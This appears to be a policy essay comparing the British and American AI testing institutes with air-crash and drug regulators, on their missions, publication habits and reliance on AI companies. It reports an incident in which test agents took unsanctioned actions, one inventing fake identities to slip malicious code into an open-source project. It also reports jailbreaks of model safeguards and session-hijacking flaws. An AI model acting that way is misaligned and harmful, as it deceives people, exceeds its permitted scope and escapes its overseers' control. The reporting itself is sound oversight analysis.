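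The updated list has eight substitutions and drops two references to a laboratory. It still uses "Department of Defense", although Trump had restyled it the Department of War a year earlier. The centre's new name came from a government-wide campaign to change vocabulary, so it reveals almost nothing about what the centre does. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the State Department extended the new wording to emails, speeches, websites and job titles.

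The centre's published evaluations changed after the 2025 renaming. In November and December 2024, the American and British institutes published results of joint pre-release tests on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. It measured the models' skills, how easily an attacker could hijack them, and how often they repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. The last test follows directly from the centre's new task of looking for foreign influence. In 2026, the centre assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and worked with the British institute on a preliminary assessment of another, Kimi K3.

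The basic technique stayed much the same. Staff still give models hard tasks, many of them in hacking, and compare the scores. The joint work with Britain, which the two governments agreed in April 2024, also survived the renaming of both institutes. But the published work now looks mainly for weaknesses in Chinese models, where it once looked for dangers in American ones. (This may overstate the shift, since the centre can test American models without publishing the results.)

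### Shallow missions or a surviving core?

On one view, the founding missions were easy to change. A single announcement removed bias as a subject of the British institute's work, and a single list of tasks turned an American safety institute into a body that also defends the industry's interests. No law prevented either change. On the other view, the core technical work survived under new labels, because the institutes kept running the same kinds of test and expanded much of their research.

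The first view fits the United States better, and the second fits Britain better. In both countries, a subject with a team and a set of working tests was more likely to last than one that existed mainly in a document. By 2025 Britain had published many tests of hacking and safeguards but very little on bias, so dropping bias meant abandoning little published work.

However, the tests that survived were also the ones that later governments wanted. No minister in London or Washington has tried to stop testing for cyber-attack or biological weapons risks, so the survival of that work does not show that the founding mission had a lasting effect. Better evidence would come from a founding concern that later became unwelcome, and loss of control is the closest example.

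President Biden's 2023 executive order, which gave the American institute much of its early work, listed three dangers from the most capable models: they could help people make weapons of mass destruction, help with powerful cyber-attacks, or evade human control. The centre's 2025 and 2026 tasks name cyber, biological and chemical risks as examples of the "demonstrable risks" it should focus on, but do not mention models evading human control. Britain kept the subject of human control and expanded it.

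The two institutes opened in the same week in response to similar worries, so when they were founded cannot explain this difference. Britain's larger budget and early recruitment of specialists in the subject may explain it, and these are also founding conditions. A simpler explanation is that Kyle wanted the research to continue and the Trump administration gave it a lower priority. Two cases are too few to show which explanation is right. The evidence for an imprint would be much stronger if a future British government tried to end the research on loss of control and the institute's staff managed to continue it.

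## Do early habits of publishing or withholding findings last?

Publishing is easier to track over time than a mission, because each report has a date and was either published or not. Accident investigators and drug regulators both work with information that companies would rather keep private, but they developed opposite publishing habits.

### Publishing the causes of crashes

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil air accidents, along with serious accidents on railways, roads and water. It can subpoena evidence and publish what it finds, but it cannot ground an aircraft, fine an airline or write a safety rule. Investigators usually publish a first account within about a month, later release a file of factual evidence, and finish with a report that gives the probable cause and recommends changes. The transportation secretary must answer each recommendation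 within 90 days but can reject it. Publishing a recommendation doesn't always get results. The NTSB asked the FAA for cargo-hold fire detectors for years before the ValuJet crash.

The duty to publish dates from 1926, before the board existed, when Congress told the Commerce Department to investigate air crashes and make their causes public. Officials at first read this narrowly, releasing statistics but withholding their findings on individual crashes, partly because they feared that lawyers would use them to sue airlines. In March 1931 a crash in Kansas killed Knute Rockne, a famous American football coach, and officials gave in to public demand for an explanation. In 1934 Congress told investigators to publish the probable cause of serious accidents and barred the use of their reports as evidence in lawsuits, which removed much of the reason for secrecy.

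The first officials' habit of secrecy therefore lasted less than a decade. The habit of publishing that replaced it survived a transfer to a new agency in 1938, the creation of the NTSB in 1967 and the board's separation from the Transportation Department in 1975. However, it is a poor example of an imprint, because the law still requires publication, which is enough to explain why the habit persists.

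The NTSB keeps some information confidential during its investigations. Manufacturers and airlines take part because they know their equipment best, and in return they may not release information while the work is going on. In June 2024 the board ended Boeing's access to information about a panel that had blown out of one of its aircraft, after a Boeing executive discussed the case with journalists. But the board decides when this confidentiality ends, and the companies cannot veto the final report.

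### Opening the drug files

The 1938 law that made companies show their drugs were safe also forbade officials to reveal trade secrets. The ban covered secret methods and processes, but the FDA treated almost all of a company's test results as trade secrets too. Companies had good reason to want this, since a rival with the full results might use them to win approval for a copy.

Opening the files even partly took several efforts. The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 gave the public a right to government records, with an exception for trade secrets. In 1974 the FDA wrote rules that let it release summaries of the evidence for approved drugs, but the full data stayed closed. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for hiding studies of an antidepressant in children. Three years later Congress required companies to post summary results from most trials of approved drugs on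 a public website, but the FDA did not send its first formal notice of non-compliance until 2021. In July 2025, without any new law, the FDA published more than 200 old letters explaining why it had at first turned down drugs that it later approved.

Europe's drug regulator, the European Medicines Agency, refused in 2007 to give Danish researchers the trial reports on two slimming drugs. The EU's ombudsman sided with the researchers in 2010, and the agency adopted a policy of publishing companies' trial reports in 2014. It suspended most of this work in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed it only in 2023.

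The flu drug Tamiflu is the usual example of what outsiders can do with full reports. Researchers from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, spent more than three years asking its maker, Roche, for them. In 2014 they concluded that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and they found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Britain had already spent over £400 million on a stockpile. (Roche disputed the analysis.)

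Secrecy about drugs lasted much longer than secrecy about crashes, most likely because drug companies could go to court to defend it, while the patients and researchers who would have gained from seeing a hidden trial's results often did not know the trial existed. Naseer and Heine describe this vested-interest mechanism, which suggests that AI bodies will also find it easier to keep withholding findings than to keep publishing them.

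### What evaluators give up for early access

Early access to AI models depends on a similar exchange. A company lets testers use a model before its release, sometimes with safeguards switched off, and the testers agree to keep much of what they learn confidential. The company protects its release plans and gets time to fix the problems they find, and the testers see dangers before the public is exposed to them.

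Outsiders can check very little of the testers' work. They may not know which version of the model the testers had, how many attempts they made, or which results they left out. Rival researchers cannot repeat a test without access to the model. Some findings reach the public only in a document that the company publishes with the model, and the company decides what goes into it. Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained to the prime minister in November 2026 that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's published work.

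Even a list of the models tested can be hard to get. In 2024, the House of Commons science committee asked the British government to confirm which models its institute had tested before release, Computer Weekly reported. When a member of the House asked about testing in October 2025, Narayan (2025) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the institute had tested over 30 models, but did not name them. The American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, but had published full reports on only a handful, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

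None of this applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, the American testers downloaded GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and ran it on their own servers. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the public tests on it. The testers measured the American models' abilities on versions with some safeguards disabled, which the public cannot use, so outsiders can fully check only the GLM-5.2 side of the comparison.

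CAISI also kept some of its tests private, which probably made the results more reliable. Once a test is public, its questions can end up in training data, and a model may score well because it has seen the answers. On a public set of science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, had said the model's coding ability fell between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The private test is better evidence against that claim than a public one would be, but readers have to trust that the test is fair.

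A second evaluator can partly check a finding by measuring the same thing. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as a leading American model from four months earlier. The AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model. Their agreement is some evidence that the findings are accurate, though weaker than it would be if the two bodies didn't share methods and software.

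### Britain publishes its tools first

DSIT's founding plan for the British institute promised to "advance the world's knowledge of AI safety", which is hard to do without publishing findings. The institute's first published results, in May 2024, were cautious. It reported that tests on five models from major companies had found safeguards easy to break, but it referred to the models by colours instead of names.

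That month it also released Inspect free of charge, under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it. A test in Inspect consists mainly of a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that sets out how the model attempts them (for example, with which tools and how many tries), and a "scorer" that marks the result. Laboratories that use the same dataset, solver and scorer can compare their scores directly. The American centre used Inspect for some of its tests of GLM-5.2. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that it was releasing more of the software behind its evaluations.

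The institute began naming models in November 2024, when it and its American counterpart published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They published another on OpenAI's o1 the following month, and had tested both models before release. The Anthropic report covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards, and in it they stated that publicly known tricks could get past most of the safeguards. Anthropic probably did not welcome that finding, so the exchange of access for confidentiality did not prevent all unfavourable findings from being published.

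The AI Security Institute did not publish an analysis of trends in its test results until December 2025, when its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covered two years of testing. The following spring, the institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, according to The New York Times. The newspaper also reported that the institute keeps a lot of research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Outsiders don't know how much work it keeps private, so they can't tell whether the published share has grown.

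The best evidence that the institute will publish awkward findings is its disclosure of an accident in its own testing. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. In late July 2026, some models did, and the institute disclosed this within about ten days. According to eWeek's summary of the disclosure, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried unsuccessfully to put malicious code into a real open-source project, inventing online identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it.

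The institute also disclosed that some agents had interacted with real people and systems beyond the scope of their tasks, although it identified no real-world harm. A less open body might have withheld this useful detail.

It is less clear that habit explains the disclosure. OpenAI had announced a similar incident days before the British tests began, and people outside the institute had already dealt with the fake identities, so the story could well have come out anyway. The institute was also investigating itself, and an outside investigator would be better placed to judge its choices to leave internet access on and switch off some of the companies' safeguards. Congress separated the NTSB from the Transportation Department for much the same reason, since an accident inquiry may have to criticise the department that runs the safety rules.

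The letter of 29 November 2026 reached the public by another route, through the prime minister's office. In four pages, de Zoete and Burnikell warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI could "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. His office published the letter the day after they sent it, just after he had quoted it to a committee of MPs and told them he would make it public. The institute also posted it on its own site. But the warning supported the international agreement Burnham was proposing, and a prime minister with other plans could have withheld the letter.

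Parliament had found the institute less forthcoming that summer. In a letter dated 7 September, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for a reply. The institute then offered a date during a recess, when members would be away. Byrne wrote that the meeting was central to the evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, but he did not accuse the institute of hiding research. The wait also overlapped with the July incident and the move to the Cabinet Office, so a busy summer could explain the delay as easily as a habit could.

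The same committee was more positive about the institute in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called the institute's work invaluable, but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models or disclosure of incidents. It listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting as one of ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

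### What the American centre has published

The American centre's known reports on particular models make a short list.

| Published | Model assessed | Developer's country | Joint with Britain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | United States | Yes |
| December 2024 | o1 | United States | Yes |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | China | No |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | No |
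| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China | No |
| 2026 | Kimi K3 (preliminary) | China | Yes |

By the end of 2024, the published reports covered two American models and no Chinese ones. Since then, at least four reports have covered Chinese models and, as far as the public record shows, none has been mainly about an American one. One or two missing reports would not change the direction of this shift. The newer reports still use American models for comparison.

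The need for consent explains part of this. The centre can download a Chinese open-weight model and publish what it likes, while a company might stop cooperating if the centre published a report on its unreleased American model. But Anthropic and OpenAI accepted publication in 2024, under the same kind of voluntary arrangement. The difference since then is a new government, which gave the centre the job of looking for weaknesses in adversaries' systems.

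In June 2026 officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put a new executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources and relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. Transformer reported that the centre went on testing, and that in May the Commerce Department had removed a web page about the centre's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

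CAISI (2026) did release the GLM-5.2 assessment during the pause, on 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's report. It was still the latest assessment on NIST's page for the centre in late November. ABC News reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

The White House has also been secretive about its own testing plans. In August it finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models but had still not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials then declined to produce key documents anyway.

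Another part of the American government kept publishing. On 18 November the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, released the results of its tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Dille (2026) reported in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that the chatbots' safeguards had failed to stop investigators from developing detailed plans. The GAO had neither of the centre's two reasons for not publishing. It works for Congress, so the White House cannot simply tell it to stop, and it was testing products that the public could already use.

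### When is secrecy justified?

Security is a strong reason to withhold some findings. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make anthrax is dangerous to publish until the company has blocked it. Even a score alone can help attackers choose which model to use. The New York Times accepted this argument when it watched the British testers at work and agreed not to name the chatbot they had broken. Officials may also need to keep a test secret so that companies cannot train for it, or classify it because it draws on intelligence about real attacks. The executive order of June 2026 called for classified tests of hacking ability and let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

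Calls for openness came from the president's own party as well as from critics. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted that the NSA's work mattered, but argued that published findings help other researchers and help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Publication also lets outsiders catch errors, as the Tamiflu researchers did, and gives companies a reason to fix weaknesses they might otherwise leave alone.

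These arguments are mostly about different information, so they conflict less than they seem to. The public can learn that a safeguard failed, how often, and whether the company has repaired it, without learning the exact words that defeated it. Computer security researchers have worked this way for years. They report a flaw privately, allow a fixed period for repairs (often 90 days), and then publish. Some abilities can't be repaired, and in those cases it may be right to wait longer before publishing.

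Security is also a poor explanation for what Washington chose to release. The GLM-5.2 report documented that the model never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building working cyber-attacks. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, and anyone with the skill can remove its safeguards, so the report is arguably more useful to a criminal than one on a closed American model, whose maker can cut off a suspicious customer. There were good reasons to publish it, since defenders need the warning too, but the same reasons apply to American models.

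### Which habits look settled?

| Habit | First seen | What it has outlasted | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain releases testing software | 2024 | A change of governing party, a new name and a new department | The institute or ministers |
| Britain reports on named models tested before release | 2024 | A new name and a new department | Any company, for its own models, or ministers |
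| Britain investigates its own incidents in public | 2026 | Nothing yet | The institute or ministers |
| Britain publishes its directors' warnings to the prime minister | 2026 | Nothing yet | The prime minister |
| America reports on American models | 2024 | Nothing; no known report since that year | The White House or any company |
| America reports on Chinese models | 2025 | A reported order to pause, at least once | The White House |

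Releasing software is the most settled of these habits. Ministers could stop the next version of Inspect but could not recall the copies that other institutes already use, and no company loses a secret when the institute gives its tools away. Because companies lose no secrets, the habit has never faced serious opposition, so it would not pass the test for an imprint.

Britain's reports on unreleased models go back further than its incident reports, but they are easier to interrupt. However committed its staff are to openness, the institute cannot publish a pre-release test of a model it never received. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the journalist Ross Kelly (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month.

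In the United States, early reporting on American models produced two joint reports and then apparently stopped, well before anyone ordered a pause. This is fairly clear evidence against a lasting imprint. NIST's much older habit of publishing technical guidance has continued under the centre's name, perhaps partly because of the agency's long history as a standards body, or perhaps only because guidance doesn't embarrass anyone. The NTSB and the drug regulators have rules, however imperfect, about what they must eventually release. No law sets a date by which either AI body must publish a finding or explain why it has not.

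## Does early dependence on AI companies become permanent?

A body that can test AI models only with the companies' permission has a reason to keep those companies happy. If it starts to let this affect what it tests or reports, the result may be regulatory capture, in which an oversight body favours the interests of the industry it oversees over those of the public. Scholars disagree about when capture begins. The timing matters because capture that develops in an agency's third decade is not an effect of its founding conditions.

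In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein described a life cycle for American regulatory commissions. Public anger leads to a law that creates a commission, which starts out zealous but inexperienced. The public then loses interest, while the regulated companies continue to deal with the commission every day. The commission slowly learns to avoid trouble with them, and in old age it mainly protects them.

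The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that agencies can serve industry from the start. He wrote that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A few companies each stand to gain a lot from a favourable rule, while millions of customers each lose a little, so the companies are the ones that organise. In one test, Stigler examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back their new competitors. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, and where railway journeys were so long that trucks posed little threat.

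Capture is a founding condition only in Stigler's theory. If he is right, an AI institute's original design should reflect the industry's preferences. If Bernstein is right, an institute founded in a period of alarm should be tough at first and softer later, so a good record over its first three years would be weak evidence that it will stay tough.

Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA's reputation, thinks scholars often conclude too easily that an agency has been captured. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), he and David Moss set a stricter standard of proof. A critic must define the public interest clearly enough for evidence to count against the definition, show that policy shifted away from the public interest towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public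 would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation does more good than harm.

Suppose an AI institute finds a flaw in a model's safeguards and waits 90 days to publish because the company asked it to. The company benefits, but so does the public if the repair takes that long. A critic would need more evidence to call the delay capture, such as the institute continuing to wait after the repair, or publishing sooner about companies whose help it didn't need.

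### How aircraft makers came to certify their own aircraft

The US government began regulating aviation in the late 1920s with very few experts, and it soon let private doctors examine pilots on its behalf. By the 1940s it was also appointing engineers at aircraft manufacturers to check designs, and in 1950 Congress wrote the practice into law. The manufacturers paid these engineers, but in this role the engineers answered to the government. They reviewed the manufacturer's evidence, such as calculations or test results, that a part met a safety rule, and signed off on the government's behalf. Government engineers were supposed to concentrate on new or critical features.

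The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handed over more of this work as aircraft became more complicated. In 1993 the GAO reported that company staff were doing up to 95% of it, and warned that the FAA's engineers were not keeping up with new technology. In 2005 the FAA began letting manufacturers run their own certification units and select and manage the people in them. Boeing's unit eventually had about 1,500 members, while the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

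Boeing's unit worked on the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017 with new software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 91 plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules. False sensor readings set off the software on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

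A US House committee reported in 2020 that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers at Boeing's urging. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the certification staff who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

The case comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. Safety is an unusually clear public interest, some of the managers' decisions went against it, and manufacturers had lobbied for more delegation. Congress pressed the FAA to delegate more in a law that President Trump signed 24 days before the first crash. But the capture was weak, since hardly anyone thinks flying would be safer without the FAA.

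In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the people manufacturers select to do certification work on its behalf, banned companies from interfering with that work, and limited the delegation of certification for new safety-critical features. Congress did not end delegation, which the FAA's acting head had told senators in 2019 would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The FAA took over issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX in 2019, and in September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again.

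US aviation regulators have depended on manufacturers' staff for about 80 years. This began because the government had too few engineers, and it probably helped keep the number low, since the FAA never had to hire enough people to do the work alone. But the founders did not determine how far the dependence would go. The arrangement behind the 737 MAX dated from 2005, and companies and legislators of the time pressed the FAA to extend it.

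An AI institute is in a weaker position than the FAA. The FAA could take work back from Boeing because no airliner can carry passengers without an FAA certificate. An AI company that stops cooperating with an institute can still release its model.

### What testers need and what companies can refuse

Garance Burke of the Associated Press compared AI testing with the work of the US road safety agency, which crashes new cars and publishes the results. That agency buys its cars from dealers, so manufacturers cannot withhold them. AI testers can similarly examine a model already on sale without the company's help, as the GAO did with four chatbots in November, but they need that help for most other work.

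| What testers need | Why they need it | Can they get it without the company's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| A model before its release | To find dangers before the public is exposed to them | No |
| A version with safeguards reduced or removed | Because a refusal can hide a dangerous ability | Only for open-weight models |
| Technical help, such as live signals from safety filters | To find weaknesses in safeguards faster | No |
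| Information on training | To judge, for example, whether the model has already seen the test questions | Rarely |
| Records of what models do in use | To spot failures that no laboratory test produced | Partly, from conversations that users share |

Companies and testers have no common standard for how much access is enough. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published in June 2026 by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. It also reports that companies were reluctant to give the EU AI Office access because it is a regulator.

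Outside monitoring could reduce the dependence. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about using public evidence to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. They recommended collecting conversations that users post online, watching for systems that copy themselves or connect to unexpected servers, and securing steady funding from outside the industry. But they conceded that companies hold much of the most revealing evidence, such as internal logs, and that public evidence alone is not enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

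Companies also have reasons to cooperate. They get expert testing, and RUSI notes that being a trusted partner of the American government may help them win contracts. The government can also use its position as a buyer. According to NIST, the American centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to help evaluate AI models that agencies may buy.

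Washington can also make it harder for companies to refuse. On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order followed a dispute over a possible security flaw, and Anthropic suspended access for all customers to be sure of complying. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the order as in effect a licensing regime. RUSI concluded that a government can order a company to provide what it now offers voluntarily. However, the commerce secretary holds this power, not the testers, and Lutnick used it to restrict who could use the models.

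### The agreements so far

| Date | Parties | Published terms on access | Other aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | US institute with Anthropic and OpenAI | Major new models before and after release | Research on measuring and reducing risks |
| February 2025 | UK government with Anthropic | Research with the British institute continues | AI in public services, science, start-ups |
| July 2025 | UK government with OpenAI | A possible programme for sharing technical information | AI in government and business, data centres |
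| December 2025 | UK government with Google DeepMind | Priority technical access to its most advanced models | AI in schools, government and science |
| May 2026 | US centre with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Evaluation before and after release | Research on security, information-sharing |

The US AI Safety Institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were the first of their kind between the US government and AI companies. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the agreements were not legally binding. NIST did not announce how long before a release the testers would get a model, or who would decide what they could publish.

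The published text of Britain's three memoranda shows what the government hoped to gain besides access. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) appeared on the day the government renamed the AI Safety Institute, and the journalist David Meyer reported the two together in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025). Most of the Anthropic memorandum concerns the use of AI in public services and the economy, and one paragraph covers the institute. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has a similar balance and includes a section on infrastructure. It lists closer work with the institute only as something the partnership "may include".

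The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) contains the clearest promise of access. It lasts 36 months and also covers exchanging information on signs that AI progress is accelerating. All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. None sets a deadline for handing over a model or mentions publishing test results.

These mixed aims give ministers a conflict of interest. The government wanted DeepMind to build a version of Gemini for English schools, but also wanted the institute to look for faults in Gemini. The DeepMind memorandum partly addresses this by stating that taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it competes for contracts. That is a sensible way to keep purchasing fair, but it doesn't protect the testers from a minister who wants good relations with the company.

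The institute also signed its own research agreement with DeepMind. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* promises shared data and joint publications. The first subjects were the reasoning that models write out before they answer and AI's effects on the economy. For *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, Kahn (2025) asked the company whether the institute could stay objective about a partner's models. William Isaac, a principal scientist at DeepMind, did not answer directly, but said the research was separate from other dealings, no money would change hands and the results would be public.

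The US institute's relationship with AI companies changed with the administration. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick saying in May 2025 that companies want somewhere to have a model checked, and that "we're not going to regulate it". The next month, NIST (2025) announced that the renamed centre would be industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research. NIST still uses that phrase for the centre under its 2026 name.

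A single contact is practical because a company would rather explain a new model once than six times to different agencies. But it makes the centre a service provider to the companies it tests, much as the FAA once treated airlines as its customers. The centre's control over this role has since weakened. Reuters, relaying a report in The Information, said that around April 2026 Lutnick had invited two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the role.

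The May 2026 agreements extended testing to three more companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier emphasis on innovation without guardrails. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards, experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

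NIST also announced that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI plan. It did not say what had changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic and OpenAI now give the testers more or less than they did in 2024. Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed its page about the May agreements, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

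The newest promises are voluntary too. Companies can decline to join the White House's August framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). At the end of September, six large technology companies signed a pact on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) described the pact as a continuation of self-regulation. On 6 December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

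The oversight bodies in both countries still rely on AI companies' consent after a change of government. This is weak evidence that founding conditions have a lasting effect, because the Trump administration openly prefers self-regulation and might have chosen the same approach if it had founded the US centre itself.

### Are the institutes captured?

People have moved in both directions between the institutes and the companies. The AI Security Institute advertises that its staff include senior former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the director who announced the American institute's 2024 agreement with Anthropic, joined that company in 2025.

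Rishi Sunak, who launched the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic. ACOBA, the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs, found no sign that he had made decisions in office in the hope of a job there (*Business Appointment Application*, 2025). It advised him not to lobby the British government for Anthropic for two years after he left office, a period that ended in July 2026. Sunak told the committee that he would give his pay to charity.

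Research on other agencies gives mixed evidence about such moves. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined law firms had generally pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill. An AI tester could likewise impress a future employer by breaking its model. Researchers could check by comparing how former OpenAI staff and their colleagues at the institutes score the same OpenAI models, but the institutes would have to open their records.

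Past work for a company can also count against someone. Collin Burns lasted four days at the American centre, and his past work for Anthropic reportedly counted against him (Slashdot, *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic controls the centre, although other companies could still have influence there.

The institutes have published findings that companies probably disliked, including the 2024 report that well-known tricks defeated most of Claude's safeguards. They have also got companies to fix things. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, summarised what Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025:

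- The two institutes attacked several versions of the filters on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They got past them with coded text and with "universal jailbreaks" (methods that work on many different requests), and Anthropic changed the filters' design.
- The American centre found two new flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Combined with a trick that hijacks an AI agent, they could let an attacker control a user's session about half the time. OpenAI repaired them within one business day.
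- The British institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in the biological safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI had given it versions trained to help with any request, and let it read the reasoning of the software that monitors for misuse.

The repairs helped the public, but they are weak evidence against capture because they also helped the companies, which don't want to sell agents that strangers can take over. The companies also reported these successes themselves and had no duty to disclose weaknesses they left unfixed. Better evidence would be a finding that hurt a company's interests, for example by delaying a release.

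Burke reported that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. Many critics of the industry also want the centre to have more money, since a better-funded tester finds more problems, but a follower of Stigler would point out that the centre cannot fine OpenAI or block its products. OpenAI's support for the budget would be less informative than what it wants in return, such as relief from stricter state laws.

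Refusals of access are the clearest sign that an oversight body depends on AI companies. Anthropic refused British testers access twice in September, but the White House had asked companies to hold models back from them, so the refusals don't show that Anthropic was trying to weaken the British institute. They fit better with another danger that RUSI describes, in which a government captures the companies. A company that negotiates alone with the US government has little power to resist, and Britain's testers can lose access as a result.

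The best argument for capture is that the American centre's duties now include opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. Since 2024, its known reports on particular models have also been mainly about Chinese ones. Both changes plausibly serve American AI companies, but Carpenter and Moss would also ask for evidence that the companies sought them. According to Burke, some critics worry that the centre's findings could be softened to suit the industry. The new duties date from June 2025, so if they reflect capture, it came with the reorganisation, not the founding.

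The evidence is thinner for Britain's institute. It depends heavily on companies and shares staff and research with them, but dependence alone is not capture. No clear record shows it changing a finding to please a company, but outsiders would probably not know if it had done so privately.

### Was it right to start with consent?

Defenders of voluntary access can reply that it gave testers knowledge that no law would have secured in 2023. Legislators would have had to define what companies must hand over when hardly anyone in government knew what to ask for. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. The British and American institutes published their first joint results from a pre-release test 21 months earlier, in November 2024.

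The testers also learned what kinds of access are useful. A law written in 2023 would probably have asked for documents and perhaps for use of the model. It probably wouldn't have mentioned live signals from safety filters or the reasoning of a monitoring system. According to Whittaker's summary, both helped testers find subtler weaknesses and companies fix them faster. Companies might also have been more guarded with a regulator, as RUSI says they were with the EU AI Office.

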